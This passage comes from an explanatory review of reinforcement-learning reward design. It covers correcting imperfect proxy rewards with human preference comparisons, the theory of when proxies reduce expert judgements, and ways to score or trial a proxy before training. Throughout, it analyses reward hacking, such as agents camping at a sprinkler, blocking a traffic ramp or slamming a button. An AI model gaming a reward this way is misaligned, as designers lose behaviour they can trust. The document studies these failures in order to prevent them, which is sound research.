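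Cao and colleagues attribute the weaker imitation results on arm tasks to gaps in the demonstrations. A reward learned from a few successful paths is a poor guide away from those paths, so the correction has more to learn there. Results with fewer or faulty comparisons fit this explanation. When the teacher answered fewer questions on the button task, the handwritten and generated proxies still led to at least 85% success, while the imitation proxy did poorly with small batches. When one answer in ten was wrong, a version built on Meta-Reward-Net reached final success of 98.8% with the handwritten proxy, 91.3% with the generated one and 46.5% with the imitation one.

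The imitation proxies also depend on resources that the comparison doesn't account for. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Learning the imitation reward then took a million steps of practice, twice the 500,000 over which comparisons were collected for the button task. By the end, the policy trained alongside the imitation reward already succeeded in every evaluation. A designer who had that policy might not need preferences at all, unless the demonstrations fell short of what people wanted.

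With camera images, the imitation proxy had a different advantage, an already trained encoder, which is the network that turns pixels into a short list of numbers for the policy. Training the imitation reward also trained this encoder, and Cao and colleagues passed it on to the policy. When they gave the same encoder to the other methods, the handwritten and generated proxies caught up with the imitation proxy and even overtook it, though the imitation proxy still learned quickly. PEBBLE still did badly, especially at sweeping. The encoder therefore explains much of the imitation proxy's lead over the other proxies, but not the advantage of having a proxy over having none.

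### GPT-5's reward for walking

A proxy can include sensible quantities and still be a poor reward, as the one GPT-5 generated for a two-legged walker shows. It uses forward speed, an upright torso and torso height, the same three quantities as the true reward. But it adds them together, whereas the true reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score.

For a walker with perfect posture, the two rewards, as shares of their maximum, are:

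| Speed (metres per second) | True reward | GPT-5's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Under GPT-5's reward, a walker that stands still already gets half the maximum, and starting to walk slowly adds almost nothing. Leaning forward by 20 degrees lowers the reward by over ten times as much as speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second raises it. The reward also falls above 1 metre per second, although walking faster is not a mistake in this task.

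Cao and colleagues conclude that the correction must cancel part of this reward before it can help. This is probably true of the penalty for speed, but it doesn't fully explain why learning was faster with the handwritten proxy. That proxy rewards only an upright torso, so it is also highest for a walker that stands still. No experiment changed GPT-5's choices one at a time.

Language models also have trouble writing rewards for the tasks known for reward hacking. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for these tasks and measured how similarly the written and true rewards ranked 500 runs. Their measure is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

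In the traffic task, a detailed description of the true reward led to a score of 1.00 when the goal was only a high average speed, but 0.17 when the goal also included safe distances between cars. In the insulin task, rewards for minimising health risk scored 0.21 with the detailed description and 0.16 with none. The study trained no policies on these rewards, so it doesn't show how well the rewards would work with a correction. But it suggests that GPT-5's success with arm tasks may not carry over to goals that require balancing several aims.

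### Partial, random and reversed proxies

Cao and colleagues also tried deliberately poor proxies. They tested the partial ones on the door lock and the others mainly on the button:

| Proxy | What it rewards | Result with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hand to object | A hand close to the object | 100% success |
| Success only | 1 when the task is complete, otherwise 0 | 100% success |
| Zero | Nothing | Starts behind PEBBLE |
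| Random | A random number | Still learns well |
| Reversed | The negative of the handwritten proxy | 100% success |

Since policies trained on the door-lock proxies alone never passed 60% success, the comparisons did real work there.

With a zero proxy, the method is PEBBLE without its initial exploration phase, which explains the slow start. The slow start also shows that the residual model's structure gives no early advantage by itself.

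A random proxy reward does less damage than one might expect. If the program draws a new number at every step, as the description suggests, no behaviour earns a higher proxy reward on average than any other. The correction network also receives each number as an input, so it can learn to subtract it.

The most informative case is the reversed proxy, which equals the distance from hand to button plus the distance the button still has to travel, so the arm gets more reward by staying away. A policy trained on this proxy alone learned nothing useful. With the correction, the success rate on the button task reached 100%. The method also learned the door lock task, but more slowly than PEBBLE.

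### How a correction reverses a proxy

A reversed proxy contains as much information as the original. Let $x$ be its value. If the correction learns

$$g(x)=-2x,$$

the total reward is $x+g(x)=-x$, which is the original handwritten proxy. Suppose the hand starts 0.3 from the button and the button has 0.1 left to travel. The reversed proxy is then 0.4 at the start and 0 once the hand has pressed the button fully. The correction changes these to −0.4 and 0, so pressing becomes the better option.

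The network can learn that lower proxy values are better from clips in which the button is never pressed. The true reward in the button task rises as the hand gets closer to the button, so the teacher prefers whichever clip shows the hand nearer, and nearly all of these preferences contradict the proxy. Because the network receives the proxy's value as an input, it can fit them all with this one rule, which still holds when the hand moves closer than it has been before.

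The training record is consistent with this. For the first 30,000 steps, the reversed proxy made up most of the total reward. By 50,000 steps, after about 500 comparisons, the total reward ranked nearly every pair the same way the teacher did, and the correction soon outweighed the proxy.

The tanh function limits the correction, so the correction can't reverse a proxy whose values span more than 2. To guard against large proxies, Cao and colleagues divide any proxy whose standard deviation exceeds 1 by that standard deviation. This would help if a designer wrote distances in centimetres instead of metres. It doesn't guarantee that every proxy can be reversed, because evenly spread values with a standard deviation of 1 still span about 3.5.

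### Is progress necessary?

The button task still ended at 100% with the reversed proxy, which makes no progress toward the true objective. Reaching 100% on that task therefore does not require the progress that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect explains the robot results.

Two features of the test limit how far this result generalises. PEBBLE already reaches about 94% on the button task, so preferences could solve the task even if the correction only cancelled out the proxy. The teacher also supplied the direction that the proxy lacked, because the true reward reflects at every step whether the hand is getting closer to its target. A proxy that rewards progress may well be necessary for picking up a cube, where PEBBLE never succeeded, but no one has tried a reversed proxy on that task.

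The conjecture is about what makes the method work, so a reversed reward can still test it, even though no designer would write one and Laidlaw and colleagues exclude such rewards from their definition of a proxy.

Nor is some progress enough, since the residual method failed in the tomato grid even though the proxy led the agent past three tomatoes.

### Other differences between the two studies

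The robot and reward-hacking experiments differ in much more than their proxies:

| Difference | Robot arms | Reward-hacking tasks | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | SAC | PPO | Partly |
| What the teacher compares | 50-step clips | Runs or pieces of 100 to 1,920 steps | No |
| Wrong answers | None in the main tests | Some | Partly |
| Training between rounds of comparisons | 5,000 steps | About 100,000 to 8 million steps | Partly |
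| Size of the proxy | Similar to the correction | Often much smaller | No |
| Can the agent undo a mistake? | Usually | Not always | No |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and rewards the agent for varying its actions. That variety could reveal alternatives that a PPO policy stops trying. The residual method did produce weaker results on robots with PPO. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used PPO for every method to keep the comparison fair, and did not try SAC.

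The length of the clips could matter even more, at least in the tomato grid. Comparing whole runs that all end at the sprinkler gives little evidence about whether standing there is good. If one of those runs were split in half, the first half would show the agent watering up to three tomatoes, and the second would show it standing at the sprinkler for no true reward. The teacher would prefer the first half, while the proxy might well give the second a higher reward. That single answer from the teacher would reveal the proxy's error without a reference policy.

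Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs to imitate human judgement better, but they acknowledge that this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit, and they suspect it caused some of the noise in their results. In the insulin task they split each run into three to save memory, and the residual method still did poorly. But each piece was 1,920 steps long, so this is weak evidence about how the method would do with short clips.

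Wrong answers from the teacher are a less likely explanation. A teacher that follows Bradley-Terry probabilities, as in the reward-hacking tasks, did little harm on the button task, where final success with the handwritten proxy was 98.5%. But how often such a teacher answers wrongly depends on the size of the rewards. If a tomato is worth 1 point, it would pick the worse of two runs that differ by one tomato about 27% of the time. Robot clips often differed by much more than 1 point, which would make wrong answers rarer.

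The two groups also trained their policies for very different lengths of time between rounds of questions. The robot arm practised for ten runs before the teacher answered more questions. In the tomato grid, a new policy trained for about 1,000 runs, which gave it time to settle on the sprinkler before anyone could correct it. The traffic policies trained for over 25,000 runs. Cao and colleagues saw only a small drop with the hand-to-object proxy on the button task, but the longest interval they tested was 40 runs, far short of 1,000.

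The proxy's scale might also affect final performance. The safeguard in the robot experiments shrinks large proxies but doesn't change small ones, so a correction could still overwhelm the smallest reward-hacking proxies.

Irreversible mistakes probably matter for insulin, because nothing the controller does after the simulated patient dies has any effect, whereas a robot hand can usually move back. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the residual method also failed in the tomato grid, where the agent can walk away from the sprinkler at any time.

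The best-tested cause is the choice of what to compare. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped the reference policy, learning slowed in every task except traffic. That result doesn't show that the robot experiments succeeded because their proxies supplied better comparisons.

### Other proxies for the reward-hacking tasks

The reward repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favours lowering rewards over raising them, so a proxy that undervalues good behaviour should be harder to repair. They tested this by changing the proxies in three tasks.

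In the grid, the proxy included an added penalty for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. Repair still came close to the best return, but it needed more comparisons. In the traffic task, the proxy was the true reward without the part that rewards speed, and a single round of comparisons was enough to repair it.

In the pandemic task, the proxy's penalty for critical cases was 20 times smaller than the true reward's. Repair worked well here too, but this isn't a clean test of an undervaluing proxy, because a smaller penalty makes the reward higher and so the proxy is still optimistic by the paper's definition. Its error is in how it weighs critical cases against lockdowns.

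Repair did not get close to the best return when the grid's proxy was a neural network with random weights, which had no information about the task. The robot arm succeeded with random numbers, but those were drawn fresh each time and so did not favor any particular place. A random network gives the same square the same reward every time. It can therefore make one arbitrary corner of the grid the best place to be, and the agent will go there and stay.

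Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning a reward from scratch when no informative proxy exists. Their method therefore needs a proxy that contains some information about the task, but the reference policy can be random.

### The same proxy from a different start

The sprinkler proxy led to reward hacking only when training started from random weights, not when it started from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain this, but the tomatoes the reference policy waters aren't on the way to the sprinkler, so it probably seldom went near it. If the policy reached the sprinkler once in 10,000 runs on average, there would be about a 90% chance that it never did so in the first 1,000, and training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. Similarly, Shang and colleagues found that errors on very unlikely outputs were harmless for a limited time.

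Starting from a good policy doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking, which occurred in the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks even though training began from the reference policy. Ordinary driving may change gradually into blocking the ramp, with each small change earning a little more proxy reward, whereas the agent in the grid has to cross to another area before it earns anything from the sprinkler.

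The grid result also complicates the conjecture about progress. A policy trained on the sprinkler proxy from random weights gets stuck, but the same proxy might be harmless or even useful when training starts from the reference policy, since it still rewards watering more tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report how the residual method performs in the grid when it starts from the reference policy.

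### Learning sooner and ending higher

When a policy trains on the proxy alone, the choice of proxy has a large effect on final performance. Ni and colleagues found that revising the language model's first rewards raised average success on the seven arm tasks from 53.2% to 83.4%, with no correction from preferences. They didn't test the unrevised rewards with a correction, so it isn't clear how much of the 30-point improvement would have remained with both sets of rewards corrected.

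A reward that speeds up early learning can still lead to worse final performance. On the peg-insertion task, Eureka, an earlier system that writes rewards as code, quickly reached about 70% success and then stopped improving. The combination of code and correction learned more slowly but ended at 100%.

On the robot tasks, a correction usually removed most of the difference in performance between proxies by the end of training. The proxy still matters if training stops early, because a method that would eventually succeed then looks like a failure. It also matters when comparisons are few or unreliable, as the poor results with imitation proxies show. In the tomato grid, however, extra comparisons didn't make up for the choice of proxy.

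### Direction and coverage

The reversed button proxy points in the wrong direction everywhere, but a simple rule corrects it, and that rule can be learned from the teacher's answers about almost any pair of clips. The sprinkler proxy rewards every tomato correctly and has an error at only one square, but it is harder to correct because the policy's runs become so similar that comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Poor coverage can therefore be a bigger problem than a wrong direction for a method that collects comparisons during training.

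A handwritten proxy for the camera tasks provides coverage but almost no direction. The reward is −1 when the hand is outside a 20-centimetre-wide corridor that runs from its starting point to the object and on to the target, and 0 inside it, so a hand that never moves earns the maximum. This proxy was nearly useless alone, but with a correction it led to success on both tasks, presumably because the corridor kept the arm's random movements where they might touch the object.

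Direction still helped, since GPT-5's proxy for the same tasks, which rewarded the hand for approaching the target and, for sweeping, the object's starting position, did better than the corridor. But a designer who can't specify a direction may still be able to specify where the useful behaviour is likely to happen, and that can be enough for the policy to learn the rest from preferences.

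## Can one tell beforehand whether a proxy will help?

One can only partly tell beforehand whether a proxy will help. Theorems describe proxies that should reduce the number of human judgements needed, but most robot tasks probably don't meet the theorems' assumptions. Designers can also score a proxy before training on it, but the score depends heavily on which behaviours are used to calculate it. A short trial of the proxy provides behaviours that are more relevant, but it can still miss reward hacking that appears late or rarely.

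### Learning from a student doctor

Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* when many cheap judgements can reduce the number needed from an expert. They write about language models and use medical advice as their example. Two university students complain of morning headaches. A student doctor blames stress and recommends painkillers. An experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test.

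Student doctors are easier to find, so most of the data comes from them. If a program pools all the data, it will learn to recommend painkillers. Zhu and colleagues instead train on the students' data first and use the experienced doctor's judgements only to adjust the result. They prove that this works under four conditions. Let $\tilde\pi(x)$ be the student doctor's distribution of answers to case $x$, and $\pi^\star(x)$ the experienced doctor's.

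| Condition | In symbols | For the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared grouping | $\tilde\pi(x_1)=\tilde\pi(x_2)$ exactly when $\pi^\star(x_1)=\pi^\star(x_2)$ | The student treats two patients alike exactly when the expert does |
| Containment | Every $\pi^\star(x)$ equals $\tilde\pi(x')$ for some case $x'$ | The student gives all the right advice to someone, perhaps to the wrong patient |
| Few dimensions | $D$ numbers are enough to specify any $\tilde\pi(x)$ | Medical advice varies in far fewer ways than text in general |
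| Smooth change | $d(\pi^\star(x_1),\pi^\star(x_2))\le L\,d(\tilde\pi(x_1),\tilde\pi(x_2))$ | If the student gives two patients similar doses, so does the expert |

Here $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $L$ is a constant. The student contributes a correct sorting of patients into groups, but none of the conditions requires the student to be right about any patient.

A small *adapter* is enough because the two doctors group patients in the same way, so the student's answer determines the expert's. For example, everyone the student gives painkillers for a morning headache should get a blood test. Each doctor's answer can be described by $D$ numbers, so the adapter only has to turn one list of $D$ numbers into another. Smoothness means that the adapter's output can't change sharply between similar inputs.

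In practice, an encoder $\tau$ turns a case into a short list of numbers and a decoder $\phi$ turns the list into an answer:

$$\tilde\pi(x)=\phi(\tau(x)),\qquad \pi^\star(x)=\phi\big(a(\tau(x))\big).$$

The program learns $\tau$ and $\phi$ from the cheap judgements, freezes them, and learns only the adapter $a$ from the expert's.

The number of expert judgements that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ then grows roughly like $(c/\varepsilon)^D$, where $c$ depends mainly on how smooth the functions are. Without the proxy, the exponent is the dimension of a general-purpose description of the cases, which is usually much larger. If $c/\varepsilon$ is 10, and ignoring other factors, the number of judgements is 1,000 for three dimensions and 10 billion for ten.

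This calculation assumes that the program has already learned $\tau$ and $\phi$ exactly from the proxy data. Both numbers are amounts of data that would suffice, so the theorem doesn't prove that learning without the proxy requires 10 billion judgements. The December 2024 version of the paper has no experiments.

### Could a robot task meet the conditions?

A robot task easily meets the condition about dimensions. A policy for a simulated arm typically outputs an average and a spread for each of four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for the gripper, so eight numbers describe any response.

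Shared grouping is much harder. Suppose a robot arm has to open a door, and the proxy rewards it only for having its hand close to the handle. Once the hand is there, the proxy gives the arm no reason to treat a closed door differently from an open one. The best policy for the true objective pulls a closed door and leaves an open one alone, which an adapter can't do if it receives the same input in both situations.

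Contact also makes it unlikely that the best action changes smoothly with the action the proxy rewards. When a gripper is almost around a cube, the distance proxy rewards a tiny movement, and once the gripper is around the cube, it rewards staying still. These are nearly the same action, but the best policy closes the gripper only in the second case.

The sprinkler proxy also breaks the grouping condition. The policy trained on it stays at the sprinkler no matter which tomatoes are dry, while the best policy's next move depends on which are dry. A learned correction worked with the door proxy even though that proxy breaks the same condition, so breaking it doesn't explain why the correction failed with the sprinkler proxy. The four conditions are sufficient for a saving, but a proxy can help without meeting them.

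They do suggest that a proxy should include every quantity that should change what the robot does, even if its weight may be wrong. A proxy that also depends on the door's angle would at least lead to different behaviour for open and closed doors.

The theory leaves out the difficulty that matters most for robots. It assumes that each case arrives independently of earlier answers and that the comparisons come from a fixed starting policy. But a robot's actions determine which state comes next, so a bad proxy can keep the robot away from the situations in which an expert's judgement would help.

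### When a better policy also covers more

A policy can improve without producing useful comparisons, as when a hand goes straight to the button and rests there. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, identify a setting in which improvement and coverage do go together. They study language models that maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

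$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the best policy $\pi^\star$, they average the ratio $\pi^\star(y)/\pi(y)$ over the responses $y$ of the best policy. This *coverage coefficient* equals one plus the chi-squared divergence between the two. It is 1 if they behave identically and very large if $\pi$ rarely does something that the best policy often does. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

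$$\text{coverage coefficient}\;\le\;1+\kappa\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa=\frac{(x-1)^2}{x-1-\ln x},\quad x=e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}.$$

The closer a policy's penalised return is to the best possible, the better its coverage must be. This is because the penalty keeps the best policy from concentrating on a single response. The best policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's by at most a factor of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, and the designer can discard any candidate outside that range before learning starts.

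The result fails without the penalty. Suppose one option is worth 1 and several others are worth 0.99. A policy that always picks one of the others is nearly optimal, but people never see the best option.

The bound also weakens quickly as the penalty $\beta$ shrinks. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy 0.1 short of the best, the coverage coefficient is at most 1.93 when $\beta=1$. When $\beta=0.1$, the bound rises to about 490 million, which guarantees practically nothing.

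Huang and colleagues use the idea to choose among several imperfect rewards. They train a policy on each reward, compare its responses with those of the policy they are currently training, and collect more data from whichever policy wins most often. Win rates are better for rejecting proxies than for approving them, because a low win rate against a good policy implies poor coverage, but a high one doesn't guarantee good coverage.

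In the experiments, a small model learned to summarise news articles, with a larger reward model used in place of people. The imperfect rewards included a score for word overlap with an expert's summary and the probabilities that two bigger models assigned to a summary. After three rounds, the policy beat one trained without the imperfect rewards in 54.0% of comparisons. It was about level with a policy that had used only the best of them, winning 50.6%. By then the method had gone back to collecting data from its own policy, which no longer had much to learn from the other policies.

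The gain is small, but the method didn't need to know in advance which reward was good. The theory would have to be extended to apply to a robot, because it covers single responses and relies on a reference policy worth staying near. SAC's bonus for varied actions works like a penalty for moving away from random actions, but a strong penalty would stop a robot arm from learning precise movements.

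### A regret bound that doesn't depend on the proxy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound for a version of their repair method. It limits the total regret over $T$ rounds of comparisons. The assumptions are that a run's return is $w\cdot\phi$ for $d$ known features $\phi$, that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the lengths of $w$ and $\phi$ are at most $W$ and $B$, both known. If the program also knows how the environment responds to actions, then with high probability

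$$\text{Regret}_T\le\tilde O\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W+\kappa\sqrt d+BW\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors, and $\lambda$ is a constant in the program's estimate of $w$. The factor $\kappa$ measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve can get. It is at least 4, and it reaches about 22,000 if returns can differ by 10, because such one-sided comparisons give little information about the exact gap. Since the bound grows with $\sqrt T$, the bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

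The constant $C_1$, which is at least 1, controls which policies people compare. The program keeps a list of every policy that could still be the best. People compare the trained policy with the reference policy if both are on the list and no other pair on the list is more than $C_1$ times as informative. Otherwise, they compare the most informative pair.

The bound does not depend on the quality of the proxy. It matches, up to constants, the bound for an earlier method that learns entirely from preferences, though the factor $C_1$ makes it slightly looser. A second theorem, for an unknown environment, has the same relation to the earlier work. Neither theorem proves that a proxy reduces the number of comparisons needed.

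Neither theorem covers the experiments. Finding the most informative pair of policies is impractical with neural networks, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set $C_1$ to 0, which turns off that part of the method. The evidence that repair saves comparisons is therefore entirely experimental.

### Scores that need the true reward

A designer might instead calculate a score for the proxy, such as its correlation with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure. Recording the behaviour is easy, but someone has to supply the true reward at every step. The correlation was also a poor predictor of whether the proxy would help, because it was positive even in the tasks where training on the proxy made the policy worse.

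Other scores measure a distance between two reward functions. They first remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between what remains of the two rewards, over states and actions that the designer chooses, and turns it into a distance:

$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

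This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of such distances. The simplest version removes the shaping from each reward, scales the result to a vector of length 1, and measures the distance between the two vectors. If the angle between them is $\theta$, this distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. A small distance limits how much true return a designer can lose by optimising the proxy.

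These distances can be computed without any training, but only if the true reward is known. They are useful for studying proxies on benchmarks, or for checking changes to a reward the designer already trusts. They also do not account for the starting policy or the learning algorithm. Shang and colleagues object that an error can change the ranking of policies without harming training, or preserve the ranking and still slow training down.

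### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their *trajectory alignment coefficient* counts the pairs that the person and the proxy rank the same way ($P$) and the pairs that they rank in opposite ways ($Q$):

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

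Here $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the proxy ranks equally, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ranks equally. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a proxy gives a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the proxy ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The safe trip, the risky car, the parked car and the crash form six pairs. The proxy's ranking matches these people's ranking on five pairs and differs on one, the risky car and the parked car, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

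Shaping does not affect the coefficient as long as both trajectories in every pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise, two equivalent rewards can get different scores.

Ranking the trajectories takes the most work. In a small grid where an agent has to find food and water, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. The trajectories have to differ, so Muslimani and colleagues take them from agents partly trained on different rewards.

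In their first user study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for this grid. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficients, they did so 93% of the time and found the task easier. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. The study therefore shows that people can use an accurate ranking, but it didn't test whether a real expert would provide one.

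Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used human judgements for a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated moon lander. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the weights of eight reward terms. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and their final rewards led to landings on the target pad in 63% of attempts. The other five saw only the return of each clip, and their rewards led to landings on the pad in 20% of attempts.

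The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are tiny and the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. The coefficient also didn't save much work, since people who had it made 44 adjustments on average and people without it made 50.

A policy can still fail when its reward agrees with a limited set of comparisons. When Muslimani and colleagues had a program choose the eight weights to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient on the same 148 comparisons, the lander reached the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 100% under the simulator's standard reward.

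### Ranking accuracy, with harmless mistakes removed

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the proxy gives the higher reward to the behaviour that people prefer. If there are no ties, the alignment coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two scores contain the same information. Accuracy is the standard test for reward models in language modelling, but a policy trained on a highly accurate reward model can still be very bad.

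Shang and colleagues adjust it using their theory of harmful and harmless errors. Let $y^+$ be the preferred response, $y^-$ the other one, and $\bar V$ the average proxy reward of the current policy's responses. Their *harm-aware accuracy* counts a comparison as correct if

$$\tilde R(y^-)<\max\big\{\tilde R(y^+),\,\bar V\big\}.$$

A wrong ranking doesn't count against the proxy if the worse response has a below-average proxy reward, because training will generally make that response rarer anyway. For instance, if a proxy scores both dropping a cube and knocking it over below the robot arm's current average, it matters little which of the two it ranks higher.

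This rule can also excuse a serious mistake, when the proxy gives a below-average score to the best response available.

The score takes little extra computation. The program has to sample responses from the policy to estimate $\bar V$, but it can reuse them for every reward model under test. The score applies only to that policy, so a designer would have to recompute it after changing the starting policy.

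Shang and colleagues tested how well the scores predict training results. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to simulate the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlation between any score and the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to comparisons of unlikely responses didn't help consistently. None of these experiments involved robots, where a policy's mistakes also change what it encounters next.

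### The choice of behaviours matters more than the score

The example of the arm that can wait, press a button or slam it shows why all these scores can mislead. The proxy overrates slamming, but the starting policy slams the button in only 1% of runs.

| Score | Behaviours as often as the starting policy produces them | All three behaviours equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.77 | −0.52 |
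| EPIC distance (0 is best) | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Alignment coefficient | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| Ranking accuracy | 95% | 33% |

The proxy does well on every measure when slams are rare and poorly on every measure when slams are common. Harm-aware accuracy gives the same percentages as ordinary accuracy here because slamming scores far above the starting policy's average.

The true return doubles early on and eventually collapses, but the left column doesn't predict the collapse and the right column doesn't predict the doubling. A small sample could make the proxy look even better than the left column does. If a person ranks 12 runs of the starting policy, there is an 89% chance that none of them contains a slam, in which case the proxy ranks them all correctly.

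A useful score would weight behaviours by how often training on the proxy will produce them. The obvious way to estimate those frequencies is to train on the proxy for a while, but then the score would not be available before training starts.

### A cheap trial

A trial requires a proxy, a starting policy and a few minutes of a person's time. The designer trains on the proxy alone for a small part of the planned training time, ideally two or three times with different random seeds, and saves the policy at several points in each run. The algorithm and starting policy should be the same as in the real run, because either can change the outcome.

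People then compare runs of the trained policy with runs of a reference policy. The reference can be the starting policy, a simple controller or even a random policy, which gave Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues useful comparisons. The two runs in each comparison should start in the same state, and the people judging them shouldn't know which policy produced which. The designer counts how often people prefer the trained policy's run, and how often the proxy reward is higher for the run they prefer.

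The number of comparisons needed depends on how clear the difference is. If people would prefer the trained policy in 70% of pairs, a majority of 20 answers will favour it about 95% of the time. If they would prefer it in 60% of pairs, reaching the same 95% takes about 65 answers, and at 55% it takes about 270. Contractors working at the speed of those in Christiano and colleagues' study would give 270 answers about short clips in less than half an hour.

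Counting single comparisons can rank two policies wrongly when one fails rarely but badly. Suppose the reward is 10 for a safe trip, −100 for a crash, and 0 for staying parked. A driver who crashes in one trip out of ten averages −1, which is worse than staying parked, but wins 90% of comparisons with a parked car.

Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid much of this problem by comparing batches of runs. Their algorithm makes a small random change to a policy, has a judge compare batches from the old and new versions, and moves in the direction that wins the majority. In the driving example, a batch of ten trips beats ten parked cars only if it contains no crash, which happens 35% of the time, so the majority now correctly favours staying parked.

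The vote can detect smaller differences in return when the batches are larger. Zhang and Ying prove that the gap below which the vote may fail shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also warn that people may find it hard to judge a large batch as a whole, so a designer might show five or ten runs side by side but not a hundred.

Finally, the designer checks which states the policy visited. For a grid, this can be a map of the squares. For an arm, it can be a list of events, such as whether the hand touched the button and whether the button moved. A more precise check lists each clip's features and compares whether the ones that matter, such as pressing, differ within the pairs. If two features always change together, the designer can't separate their effects using the answers.

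The two results suggest different next steps:

| Does the trained policy usually win? | Do the pairs differ in what matters? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learn a correction from the policy's own runs |
| Yes | No | Add random movement, or runs of other policies |
| No | Yes | Keep the proxy and repair it with the same kind of comparison |
| No | No | Find a reference policy that behaves differently, or rewrite the proxy |

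The answers aren't wasted if the proxy passes, because they can serve as the first comparisons for the correction.

### What a trial can miss

The clearest danger is reward hacking that starts after the trial ends. The slamming arm would pass a short trial because its true return rises at first. If people compare saved versions of the policy and start to prefer an earlier one to the latest, the true return has probably passed its peak. But this check works only if the trial runs long enough to include the peak.

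A trial can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run out of twenty has about a 5% chance of not appearing in sixty runs, and one that occurs in one run out of a thousand would probably not appear. Starting some runs in risky situations would expose more of these failures, provided the designer can think of such situations.

Other problems don't show in a clip. A person watching an insulin controller for an hour can't see its effect over 20 days. A map of visited squares wouldn't show that a reward model rewards returning to a tomato that is already wet, because the error depends on what happened earlier in the run, not on the agent's position.

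Another problem with repeated trials, Muslimani and colleagues point out, is that a designer who keeps rewriting a reward until training goes well may end up with one that suits only that algorithm and that version of the environment. A final check with another seed or a slightly different environment would catch some of these cases.

A trial can also lead one to reject a proxy that would have worked. The reversed button proxy and the corridor proxy for the camera tasks would probably both fail a trial, yet both led to success once a correction was added. When comparisons are easy to collect, it may be better to extend the trial to include one or two rounds of correction before rejecting the proxy.
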